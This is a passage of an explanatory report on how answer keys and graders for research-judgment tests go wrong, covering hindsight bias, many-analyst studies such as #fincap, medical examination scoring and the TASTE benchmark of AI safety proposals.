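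The evidence from emergency medicine is more mixed. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, published by St Emlyn's, reports a 2019 study by Banham-Hall and Stevens in which clinicians reviewed case notes with different endings. In a headache case, reviewers scored the care as poor when the patient died and adequate when the patient fully recovered, but in a chest pain case the ending made no difference. Senior clinicians were as prone to the bias as junior ones. Aiyer and colleagues cite other work in which seniority weakened outcome bias, so choosing senior reviewers is at best an unreliable protection. Banham-Hall and Stevens also point out that British hospitals have a legal duty to be open with families about errors, so a biased review could lead them to tell a family that a mistake killed the patient when it didn't.

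### Finding faults in the reasoning

An evaluator might try to avoid the problem by asking reviewers to look for specific faults in the reasoning instead of giving an overall verdict. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested a similar approach in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* They gave 37 physicians eight case reports and a list of cognitive biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, and asked which ones were present. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and an error in the other half.

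The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present was at or barely above chance, with scores for individual biases between 0 and 0.044 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A checklist doesn't make a review objective if its items need interpretation. Similarly, when a grader lists the errors of judgment in the transcript of a failed AI research session, the list may be long partly because the grader knows the session failed, and a second grader might write a different one. Both problems should be smaller for items that graders can check against the record, such as whether the investigator looked at a particular log before changing a setting.

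### When an outcome is fair evidence

Outcomes still have some value in judging decisions, because good decisions lead to good results more often than poor ones do. Baron and Hershey accept this and describe two legitimate uses. People can learn from an outcome about the odds in similar situations later. A reviewer who doesn't know what information the decider had can also get some hint of it from the outcome. If all anyone knows about a decision is that a space shuttle exploded, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision and open an inquiry.

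Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of a fair adjustment. Suppose good decisions succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 50%, and the reviewer starts with no idea which kind this was, so the prior probability of a good decision is 50%. Then

P(good | success) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 58%

P(good | failure) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.40 ≈ 38%

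One result shifts the reviewer's judgment by 8 to 13 points, which is a real change but leaves the question nearly as unsettled as before.

A reviewer who has already formed a view from the record should change it even less. Someone who is 90% sure that a decision was good should still be 84% sure after learning that it failed. Even if poor decisions always failed, the reviewer should still be 73% sure, because good decisions fail 30% of the time. A reviewer who firmly approves of a decision before seeing the result, then condemns it after learning that it failed, has changed their view much more than these odds justify.

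If a reviewer knows everything the decision-maker knew, and has worked out from it how good the decision was, learning the outcome should not change the reviewer's judgment. Research records rarely give a reviewer that much information, because they omit whatever the researcher didn't write down.

Outcomes are much more informative when there are many of them. In the example, each success multiplies the odds that the decisions were good by 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.6. Seven successes in ten decisions raise a 50% prior to 69%, and 28 in 40 raise it to 96%. This assumes that the decisions are independent and that one person's decisions are all good or all poor, which is too simple for real researchers. Still, it suggests that evaluators should use outcomes to assess a long record and be wary of using them to grade a single decision.

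### What reduces the bias

Telling people to disregard the outcome is the simplest remedy for hindsight bias and one of the weakest. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average shift caused by knowing the outcome from 10.8 points to 9.2.

Hiding the outcome works much better, because reviewers can't be swayed by what they haven't seen. The record needs some care, since a late message such as "reverting this" can give the outcome away. Reviewers will also know the outcome before opening the file if a hospital sends out only cases that went wrong, so the set should include ordinary cases that went well.

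Another remedy is to have reviewers argue for the alternatives. Fischhoff suggests that people who know what happened find it hard to imagine other outcomes, and writing down reasons for those outcomes counters that. In a 1988 experiment, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. Aiyer and colleagues describe a related 2016 result in which Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decider's intentions before asking for a rating. In a replay evaluation, the grader would write the best case for each option before choosing between them. This is a reasonable fallback when the outcome can't be hidden, but it relies on the grader to correct for an influence that people often don't notice.

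Reviewers can also commit to a rating before they learn the outcome. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, participants gave both versions of a case the same rating in 46% of pairs, and many explained that they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. This supports early rating only indirectly, because the first version they saw also included an outcome. The early rating has to be in writing because people's memories of their own forecasts move towards what happened, as the Nixon study shows.

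Unlike blinding alone, this remedy still lets the reviewer learn from the outcome. A reviewer who changes the score after learning the outcome has to name the fact that justified the change. For example, a log showing that the cluster had no free machines is a good reason to revise a rating, but the fact that the work failed usually isn't.

### Whether model judges have the same bias

There is little evidence on language models, and most of it is not about grading decisions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes a preregistered test modelled on the human hindsight experiments. The test used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, without access to its earlier answers, it was told that one of the outcomes had happened and asked to ignore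 that and reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone.

Jhang ran this test on four configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort. All four gave an outcome a slightly lower probability after learning that it had happened, which is the opposite of what people do, as if they were overcorrecting. The shifts were probably at least 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. When Jhang dropped the instruction to set the outcome aside but still asked for a retrospective estimate, the answers rose by 3.9 points in Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort.

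This is mildly reassuring about a judge that is explicitly told to ignore the ending. But the situations come from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and they are much simpler than a research log. Jhang also cites contrary evidence from a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which models comparing clinical timelines shifted their answers with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias. A model judge's task in a replay is closer to comparing two timelines than to estimating the probability of an everyday event.

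A model with no hindsight bias could still have outcome bias. It might estimate correctly that the researcher's step had a 60% chance of working and then prefer the alternative because the step failed. Jhang's experiment could not detect this, because the models in it did not rate any decisions.

An evaluator could use Caplan and colleagues' design to test directly whether outcomes sway an AI judge. The evaluator would write two short endings for each research session, one in which the researcher's step worked and one in which it failed, and give them to separate runs of the same judge. If the verdicts moved by anything like 30 points, as the anesthesiologists' did, they would depend heavily on the ending. Runs with no ending, a baseline that Aiyer and colleagues' replication lacked, would show whether failures lowered the verdicts or successes raised them. The test would be easier to run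 on a model than on doctors because a fresh run has no memory of the other versions.

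## Many research teams given the same data and question

Even a grader who can't see how a session ended may mark a good answer wrong if several choices were sound and the answer key credits only one. How often this happens depends on how much competent researchers diverge on the same task. Ordinary projects don't show this because only one team carries out each project. In a many-analyst study, organisers give dozens of teams the same data and question and compare what they submit.

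### Red cards and brain scans

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the teams had the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. They commented on one another's methods and could revise their own before submitting a final answer.

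The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 means skin tone made no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, which means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different sets of control variables, drawn from factors such as a player's position and height.

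The full range overstates the disagreement. The estimate of 2.93 was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39. Most teams roughly agreed on the size of the effect, but two teams picked at random would have had only a 56% chance of agreeing on whether it was statistically significant.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans, taken while 108 people made risky choices. Each team reported whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses that linked activity in one brain region to a feature of the task. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way.

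For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, and for each of three others only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On those five, two randomly chosen teams would have agreed between 53% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% if each team had flipped a coin.

The teams' evidence was more consistent than their verdicts. Each team also submitted a map of activity across the whole brain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report in the study's supplement that 32 teams' maps correlated above 0.7 with the average pattern. When the researchers pooled all the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses, though not always in the region the hypothesis named. A yes-or-no verdict can turn a small difference between two similar maps into opposite answers, so an answer key made of verdicts would look more arbitrary than the research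 behind it.

### Nonstandard error

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these studies, a finance project called #fincap with 164 teams. The teams received records of 720 million trades in a European stock-index future from 2002 to 2018. They had to estimate the average yearly change in six features of the market, such as its efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) and the share of trading done on behalf of clients.

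Menkveld and colleagues call the variation that comes from analysts' choices nonstandard error. The more familiar standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the same analyst repeated the same method on fresh data. They write team *j*'s estimate as

*X*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ + *ε*ⱼ

where *e*ⱼ is the value that the team's chosen method would settle on with unlimited data, and *ε*ⱼ is the sampling error. Their measure of nonstandard error is the interquartile range of the estimates, which is the width of the middle half.

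Suppose a new tool saves these numbers of minutes on ten jobs: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 30. Many teams must estimate how much time the tool typically saves. If 40% of them take the mean, they get 6.0 minutes. Another 30% drop the 30 as a fluke and get a mean of 3.3, and the last 30% take the median and get 3.5. The middle half of the estimates runs from 3.3 to 6.0, so the nonstandard error is 2.7 minutes, even though every team had the same ten numbers and calculated correctly.

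The standard error of the plain average also happens to be about 2.7 minutes. With 1,000 similar jobs, it would shrink to about 0.27, but the nonstandard error would stay near 2.7 because the teams would still disagree about how to handle the long jobs.

In #fincap, the median estimate for market efficiency was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the teams' estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points, a range called the nonstandard error. The median team's standard error implies that this range would have been about 3.4 points if each team had drawn fresh data and analysed it in the same way. Analysts' choices therefore added more uncertainty than sampling did. Even for the clients' share of trading, which takes little more than counting to measure, the nonstandard error was 1.2 points around a median fall of 3.3%.

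The teams underestimated how much their results would differ. Menkveld and colleagues offered them money for accurate predictions of the standard deviation across teams, and the predictions averaged 72% below the true figure. A few extreme estimates inflated the true figure, but after the researchers removed them, most teams' predictions were still too low for five of the six questions. Anyone who builds a test from past work may therefore be wrong to assume that the recorded step was the obvious one.

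### How much of the spread comes from mistakes

Some of these differences were errors. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) argues that three avoidable pitfalls contributed to the variation in such studies. If bad analysis explained nearly all the variation, a test builder could score AI judgment against the one path the original researchers took, after checking that they were competent.

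Some teams made clear mistakes. In the brain-imaging study, seven teams' maps for two of the hypotheses ran opposite to most of the others, and four of those teams had set up their statistical models incorrectly. In the red-card study, ten teams controlled for a player's club or league. Other analysts questioned these controls because the data listed only each player's current club and league, while the red cards went back over whole careers.

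#fincap has a more striking case. Many teams measured the trend in market efficiency by averaging the percentage change from one period to the next. In a standardised rerun, this method gave a median yearly change of −4.56% with annual data, −200% with monthly data and −23,000% with daily data. Measures of this kind can't be negative, so they can't really fall by more than 100%. Fitting a straight line through the data avoided the problem, but only about a third of teams did that.

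In the red-card study, better-rated teams did not agree more closely than lower-rated ones, which suggests that mistakes did not drive the spread in estimates. Teams whose peers all rated their methods middling or better had a median odds ratio of 1.31 and a typical distance from that median of 0.15, compared with 1.28 and 0.12 for the lower-rated teams. Estimates from the nine most statistically expert teams were as spread out as the rest. A later review by analysts who knew each technique well found no link between flaws in a method and the size of its estimate, but this is a weak test because flawed methods can err in both directions.

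The #fincap results were different. A one-standard-deviation increase in paper ratings was associated with a 33% smaller nonstandard error, and a similar improvement in how well a team's code reproduced its results was associated with a 25% smaller one. Team credentials hardly mattered. A one-standard-deviation increase in team quality was associated with a 2.8% larger nonstandard error. With 164 teams and six questions, #fincap could detect patterns that a study with 29 teams would miss.

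There are two reasons for caution about the 33%. First, #fincap's reviewers read whole papers, including the estimates, so they may have marked a team down because its estimate looked odd, much as the anesthesiologists marked down care that ended in a permanent injury. Reviewers in the red-card study's main round of ratings saw the methods without the results. Second, the finding changed with the analysis. In the 2021 working paper, the spread varied "only weakly" with ratings, reproducibility or team merits. The published version uses methods that are less sensitive to extreme estimates. That choice is reasonable, but it is also an example of the problem under study, in which reasonable analyses of the same data give different results.

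Taken at face value, a 33% cut would reduce the spread for market efficiency from 6.7 points to about 4.5, which is still more than sampling error implies. So mistakes probably explain a good part of the variation, especially the most extreme estimates, but much of it remains among analyses that reviewers rated highly.

Feedback reduced the spread among the #fincap teams' results by 47% over three further rounds. In those rounds the teams read reviewers' comments and the five best-rated papers, and at the end they could adopt another team's result even if they could not reproduce it. Some of the agreement may therefore be imitation. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes this pattern in a pilot of the #fincap design with AI agents. Review by other agents did not remove the spread, and the convergence that did occur seemed to come from copying exemplar papers.

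### AI agents on the #fincap task

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the six #fincap questions to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and compared 158 runs with the 164 human teams. The exchange that owns the data did not allow the researchers to send it to the model, so the model wrote code from a description of the data and the researchers ran the code on their own computers.

| Yearly change in | Human median | AI median | Human nonstandard error | AI nonstandard error |
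|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1% | −0.2% | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Trading cost | 0.0% | −0.2% | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Clients' share of trading | −3.3% | −3.7% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Trading cost for clients | 0.1% | −0.8% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of client trades made by market orders | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0% | 1.0% | 21.4 | 4.5 |

The human and AI estimates had significantly different distributions on every question except general trading cost. Huang and colleagues describe the AI estimates as generally less dispersed. The AI interquartile range was narrower on only three of the six questions, but the range of the middle 80% of estimates was narrower on five, because the AI runs produced fewer extreme values.

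The exception is the question about market orders, which are orders to trade at once at the best available price. A tenth of the AI runs gave a growth rate of 120% a year or more for the share of market orders. No share can more than double every year for 17 years, so these runs presumably contain a bug. The cause may be that the field identifying market orders covers only part of the period.

Huang and colleagues classified each analysis by its choices at a few standard decision points, then recomputed the estimates from those choices alone to see which decisions explained the differences. For market efficiency, the choice of how to measure a trend affected the median most. All 158 AI runs fitted a straight line, compared with 36% of human teams. Almost none of the AI runs used daily data, compared with 32% of human teams, and none trimmed or capped outliers, compared with 34% of human teams.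 Fitting a line avoids the method that produces the absurd −23,000% figure, which is a large part of why the AI runs' recomputed estimates were less spread out.

This explanation applies better to the recomputed estimates than to the originals. The recomputed medians for market efficiency were 3.5% for the AI runs and −4.8% for the humans, a far wider gap than in the results they originally reported. Menkveld and colleagues warn that estimates simplified in this way predict teams' own estimates poorly.

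Huang and colleagues call the AI's departures from the human distribution "AI errors", but they take no position on whether the AI was wrong. Low-quality human work doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the eight human teams that scored highest on credentials, reproducibility and ratings had medians close to those of all 164, although eight is a small group. The model may also have seen the #fincap paper in training. It could not complete passages from the paper, which is mild evidence against memorisation, and Huang and colleagues argue that any leakage would have made its choices more like the humans'.

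The 158 runs are also repeated samples from one model rather than the work of 158 independent analysts, and three other OpenAI models made similar choices. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) cites work by Gao and Xiao in which AI agents given the same kind of questions about New York Stock Exchange data also reached varying results. Repeating a model's analysis therefore yields some variety, but within a narrower set of methods than a group of researchers would use.

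### One path as the answer key

A project's record contains one team's path, and these studies suggest treating it as a single draw from a distribution. The #fincap data make it possible to estimate what that does to a score. Suppose a tester picks one human team at random and uses its seven decisions on market efficiency as the key. The counts that Huang and colleagues published give the chance that another human team, or an AI run, made the same decision:

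| Decision | Another human team matches | AI run matches |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to drop the start and end of each trading day | 64% | 76% |
| Whether to exclude certain days | 72% | 83% |
| How to treat outliers | 49% | 66% |
| Daily, weekly, monthly or annual data | 35% | 39% |
| How to measure the trend | 47% | 36% |
| Which measure of efficiency to use | 53% | 55% |
| Which time intervals the measure compares | 23% | 14% |
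| Average | 49% | 53% |

A typical human team would score 49%, even though the answer key comes from the same group of teams. A test-taker who always chose the most popular option for each decision would average only 61%, so a model that scores 53% is close to the top of the achievable range. A reader who took 100% as the target would badly underrate it.

The AI runs also match the humans slightly more often than the humans match one another, because they choose common options, such as leaving outliers alone, where the human teams are divided. They lose marks for fitting the trend with a straight line, though that is arguably the better method. A tester could reduce the problem by crediting several answers.

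The seven decisions come from a fixed menu, and the teams did not choose the question. Matching whole paths would be much harder, because the menu allows 1,440 combinations for market efficiency and most of the paths used were taken by only one team. However, Menkveld and colleagues expect published estimates to vary less than those in their study, because published papers go through more rounds of criticism. An answer key taken from a finished paper may therefore be less idiosyncratic than one taken from a team's first attempt, although some of the agreement among published papers could again be imitation.

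## Expert panels as the answer key in medical examinations and AI tests

Anyone who accepts several answers to a question has to decide which ones get credit and how much. Medical examiners have worked on this problem since the 1960s because they test trainees on cases that competent doctors would handle differently. Their most direct solution is a panel key, an answer key built from the judgments of several experts instead of one historical solution.

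### Patient management problems

Early attempts to measure clinical reasoning used the patient management problem, which simulated a patient on paper. The examinee read the patient's complaint, then chose what to ask, which tests to order and what treatment to give. Examiners gave credit for each action and used the total as the measure.

*Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019) describes the results as disappointing. Experts took different routes through the same case and disagreed on how much credit each decision deserved. An examinee's scores on different cases also barely correlated, at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

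Adding up credit for actions can also reward thoroughness over skill. If a key gives one point for each of 20 useful questions and tests, a student who works through all of them scores 20, while an experienced doctor who reaches the same diagnosis after six scores only 6. A grader who counts the sensible ideas in a model's research plan would make the same mistake.

The low correlation between cases means that an examiner needs many of them. If *r* is the average correlation between two cases, the reliability of a test with *k* cases is

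*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where 1 would mean that a fresh set of cases ranked everybody in the same order. A half-day examination had room for only 10 to 12 patient management problems. With correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, ten cases give a reliability of 0.53 to 0.71, which is low for deciding who may practise medicine. If research judgment depends on the case to the same extent, forty questions about one project are closer to one case than to forty.

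### Key-feature questions

Georges Bordage and Gordon Page, two specialists in medical assessment, proposed leaving out most of the case and testing only what they called key features. A key feature is a critical step in solving the problem, a step where examinees are likely to go wrong, or an aspect that doctors find difficult in practice. The Medical Council of Canada replaced patient management problems with key-feature questions in its qualifying examination in 1992.

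The Council's manual for question writers, *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012), includes a case about a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant and has had two hours of heavy, painless bleeding. The candidate writes down a leading diagnosis, then picks immediate steps from a list of 16. Four things earn a point each:

- naming placenta previa, in which the placenta lies over or near the cervix
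- ordering a pelvic ultrasound
- not performing a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding
- not sending the patient home.

The case score is the average of the four. A candidate who gets everything right but also orders the pelvic examination scores 0.75. One who ticks seven steps, hoping to include the right ones, loses all three points that depend on the list and scores 0.25. Sensible extras such as a blood count don't change the score if the total stays within the limit of six, so doctors can take different routes without losing marks.

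Expert keys can also contain simple mistakes. This key deducts a point for choosing option 9, which it describes as a fetal scalp monitor, but on the candidate's list the monitor is option 7 and option 9 is a blood-clotting test.

Experts agree much more on the critical steps than on the full sequence of steps. In a 1995 study, the directors of students' hospital training across Canada received only the problem, the patient's age and the clinical situation, and they named 94% of the committee's key features.

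The examination has about 32 cases in three and a half hours, and its reliability is about 0.70. The Council calls this a huge improvement on patient management problems, although the correlations above suggest that the improvement may have been modest. The manual gives an estimate of 45 to 50 cases for a reliability of 0.80, but putting its own figures into the formula gives about 55.

More important evidence comes from outside the examination. The manual says key-feature scores are the best predictor of future complaints, and cites 2007 research by Tamblyn and colleagues. If a committee agreed on answers that were wrong about good medicine, its scores would be less likely to predict which doctors attract complaints.

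Key-feature questions work best when a decision has only a few defensible answers. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth distinguish such decisions from broader clinical reasoning, where several answers may be good depending on the situation. The question of which experiment to run next often has several good answers too.

### A valid method that the examiners did not foresee

Examiners marking public mathematics examinations in England follow a set of instructions called a mark scheme, which generally requires them to give a valid alternative method equivalent credit and to consult a senior examiner if they are unsure. Suppose a question asks for the largest rectangle that 20 metres of fence can enclose, and the mark scheme expects calculus. A student could earn the same credit by calling one side *x*, rewriting the area *x*(10 − *x*) as 25 − (*x* − 5)², and pointing out that this can't exceed 25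 square metres.

The rule works because an examiner can check the student's algebra on the page. A grader who reads an unexpected research plan usually can't tell from the page whether it would have worked. Asking senior examiners would still help, but they would be giving an opinion about the plan rather than checking a proof.

### Script concordance tests

The script concordance test goes further than key-feature questions by giving partial credit when experts disagree. Its name comes from the theory that doctors store knowledge of each disease as a "script" of how it typically unfolds. In an example from *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), a 63-year-old woman arrives at hospital with weakness on her left side. The doctor is considering a brain metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body,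 then finds that a CT scan without contrast dye is normal. The examinee rates how this finding affects the hypothesis of a metastasis, from −2 (rules it out, or nearly) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (makes it certain, or nearly).

A panel of experienced doctors answers the same question. The most common answer earns full credit, and every other answer earns its number of votes divided by the votes for the most common one. Suppose ten doctors answer the question about the scan:

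| Answer | Panel votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

A doctor who answers like a randomly chosen panel member scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77 on average, while someone who can predict the majority answer scores 1 every time. A high score can therefore come from knowing what most doctors think, as well as from reasoning like one of them.

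The formula can also give credit to contradictory answers. If four doctors choose −1, four choose +1 and two choose 0, then −1 and +1 both earn full marks. The scan can't make a tumour both more and less likely in the same patient, so at least four of the experts are wrong.

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) states the method's assumption that closer agreement with the panel reflects better use of the information. A more recent study, *Pain Management in Older Adults*, had 13 geriatricians set the answer key and acknowledges that the scores measure agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard.

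Some evidence supports the assumption. Lubarsky and colleagues examined three published tests with reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.90. In two of them, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) scored higher on average than medical students, though one of those two included only eight students. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist examinations in German-speaking countries, cites a 2001 study in which script concordance scores predicted later performance in oral examinations.

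But these reliabilities measure how consistently the questions rank examinees once the key is fixed, not how the ranking would change if different doctors had set the key. Earlier research recommended at least 15 panel members for important examinations and found that reliability was much lower with fewer than ten. The rise in scores with training is also ambiguous, because training both improves judgment and teaches people to think like their teachers.

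### Scoring well by staying near the middle

In 2013, Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Georges Bordage published a critique of the test. They reanalysed data from an earlier study and calculated that someone who answered 0 to every question, without reading any of the cases, would have outscored most of the real examinees.

The middle answer does well because panels often split between neighbouring answers, and 0 is next to both −1 and +1. In the example above, it earns 0.5, while guessing at random among the five answers earns 0.33 on average.

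Lubarsky and colleagues replied that Lineberry's data came from a panel of only eight doctors. They repeated the calculation on their three tests, whose panels had 16 to 42 members.

| Average score | Medical students | Residents | Always answering 0 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 51.6 | 71.2 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 63.6 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | None tested | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

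With these larger panels, always answering 0 no longer beat most examinees. But it matched the average medical student in radiation oncology, and it would have passed two of the three tests with a pass mark two standard deviations below the mean. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees used this strategy, but they accepted that it significantly threatened the test's validity.

A more natural tactic is to avoid only the extreme answers. In the same three tests, the panel's most common answer was −2 or +2 on 15% to 29% of the questions. A test-taker who never chose either could therefore earn full credit on at least 71% of them. See, Tan and Lim found that the advantage disappeared when the panel's most common answer was extreme on half the questions.

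The two sides also disagreed about how many answers the scale should have. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage recommended three instead of five, partly because the five-point scale is easy to misunderstand. Lubarsky and colleagues found that using three answers raised the score from random guessing by 8 to 15 points, and they preferred to keep five. They suggested that questions where the panel's most common answer is 0 should make up less than 10% of the test. In the radiation oncology data, this made answering 0 to every question far less effective and lowered reliability only from 0.90 to about 0.87. But it also leaves fewer questions that test whether a doctor can recognise irrelevant information.

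Test builders who ask AI models for ratings should watch for the same problem. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models rate research hypotheses on a nine-point scale, and the ratings clustered just above the middle. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely reduced the clustering. A panel key with partial credit could reward this clustering as if it were good judgment.

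### How TASTE built its key

TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, makes the model choose between two proposals, so it gains nothing by hedging. To build it, Baig and colleagues collected 93 proposals by human researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own and filtered the set down to 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals, and the team kept three for each question, or 135 in all.

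Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, the level of a full-time alignment researcher, and reported their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had an average of about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

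Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. This is a good design because giving in to a persuasive partner doesn't raise the measured agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
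| Any | 53% | 49% |

Only the strongly confident researchers agreed more after discussion. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points and the rise from 59% could be chance. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which is some evidence that discussion did more than cancel out random variation.

Baig and colleagues then selected pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

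The 77% figure for human agreement comes from 85 of these pairs, since the other seven produced ties. Often no researcher in the opposing pairs had rated both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores that could come from two different people, which they think slightly understates agreement. In their summary of the work, they also report a stricter measure that uses only researchers who scored both proposals. It gives 83% agreement but covers just 50 pairs.

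The 77% figure may also be too high. Baig and colleagues used the same ratings to justify the filters and to estimate agreement, which tends to inflate the estimate. They found much lower agreement on another 24 questions, for which they generated proposals differently and had ratings from only four of the researchers.

The answer key is also less collective than it first appears. One researcher supplied the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs and another for 27, while four of the ten supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the opposing researchers' scores favoured the other proposal, so a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

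### What the models scored

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 59%, and the average across all 19 was 52%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, we would expect the best score to be about 60% by luck.

Fable 5's result may still reflect some skill, because its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. But both experiments used the same 92 pairs, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

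The ranking of models also depends on the instructions. In the main test, each model predicted which proposal a particular researcher preferred. When Baig and colleagues instead asked each model which proposal it preferred itself, Fable 5 stayed at 60%, but Claude Opus 5 went from 51% to 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, also reached 62%.

Models made some errors because they judged how closely a proposal answered the question behind it, although the instructions said to judge the proposal's quality and not its closeness to the question. They often did this when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 chose correctly on only 31% of those 18 pairs, compared with 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on the 18 pairs from 31% to 47%.

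The comparison with people is also uneven because the researchers gave their scores after a discussion, while each model answered alone. Many of the test's pairs include at least one of the same four proposals. Without those pairs, 52 remain, and on these human agreement falls to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8, which is too small to measure reliably with 52 pairs.

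### What the filters take out

Filtering for confidence and a large score gap makes a test fairer to grade because it removes pairs where both proposals are about equally good, but it also makes the test narrower. Among proposals that answered the same question, only 18 of 285 comparisons made after discussion passed both filters.

To find out why researchers disagreed, Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 17%, a researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% a researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% the text confused both researchers. A good test should remove disagreements like these, and discussion can resolve many of them.

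Another 23% came from different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would still succeed in new settings. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently. These judgments are the hard parts of choosing a research project, and filters that favour agreement tend to remove disagreements about them along with the misreadings.

Most of the remaining pairs compare a weak proposal with an adequate one. The researcher who set the key gave half of the 50 proposals a score of 1 or 2, and only eight a 4 or 5. A model could do well by spotting poor ideas and still not help a laboratory choose among five good ones. A script concordance test keeps such contested questions and gives partial credit, but its scores then depend more on who sat on the panel.

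### Whether agreement means that experts are right

Test builders often treat human agreement as the highest score a model could reasonably reach. Whether 77% is that limit depends on why the researchers agree.

Suppose each pair has a better proposal, and each researcher picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

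An agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would match the key on 87% of pairs, 10 points above the supposed ceiling. To score higher, it would have to reproduce the researchers' mistakes.

Models can learn to imitate individual researchers. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier ratings, Kimi K3's score rose to 66%. But the models' explanations often relied on simple rules about a particular researcher's habits, such as which techniques they liked. Baig and colleagues therefore left the examples out of the main test.

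The calculation changes if researchers share mistakes. Suppose 40% of the pairs depend on a false assumption that every researcher believes, so they all pick the worse proposal. On the other 60%, each researcher is independently right three times in four, so two researchers agree on 62.5% of those pairs. Overall agreement is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 77.5%, almost the same as before. But each researcher is right on only 45% of the pairs, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

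The second set of numbers is deliberately pessimistic, but agreement alone can't rule it out. The ten researchers came through two organisations in a young field, so they probably share some untested beliefs. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it is much less likely to correct a belief that both people hold.

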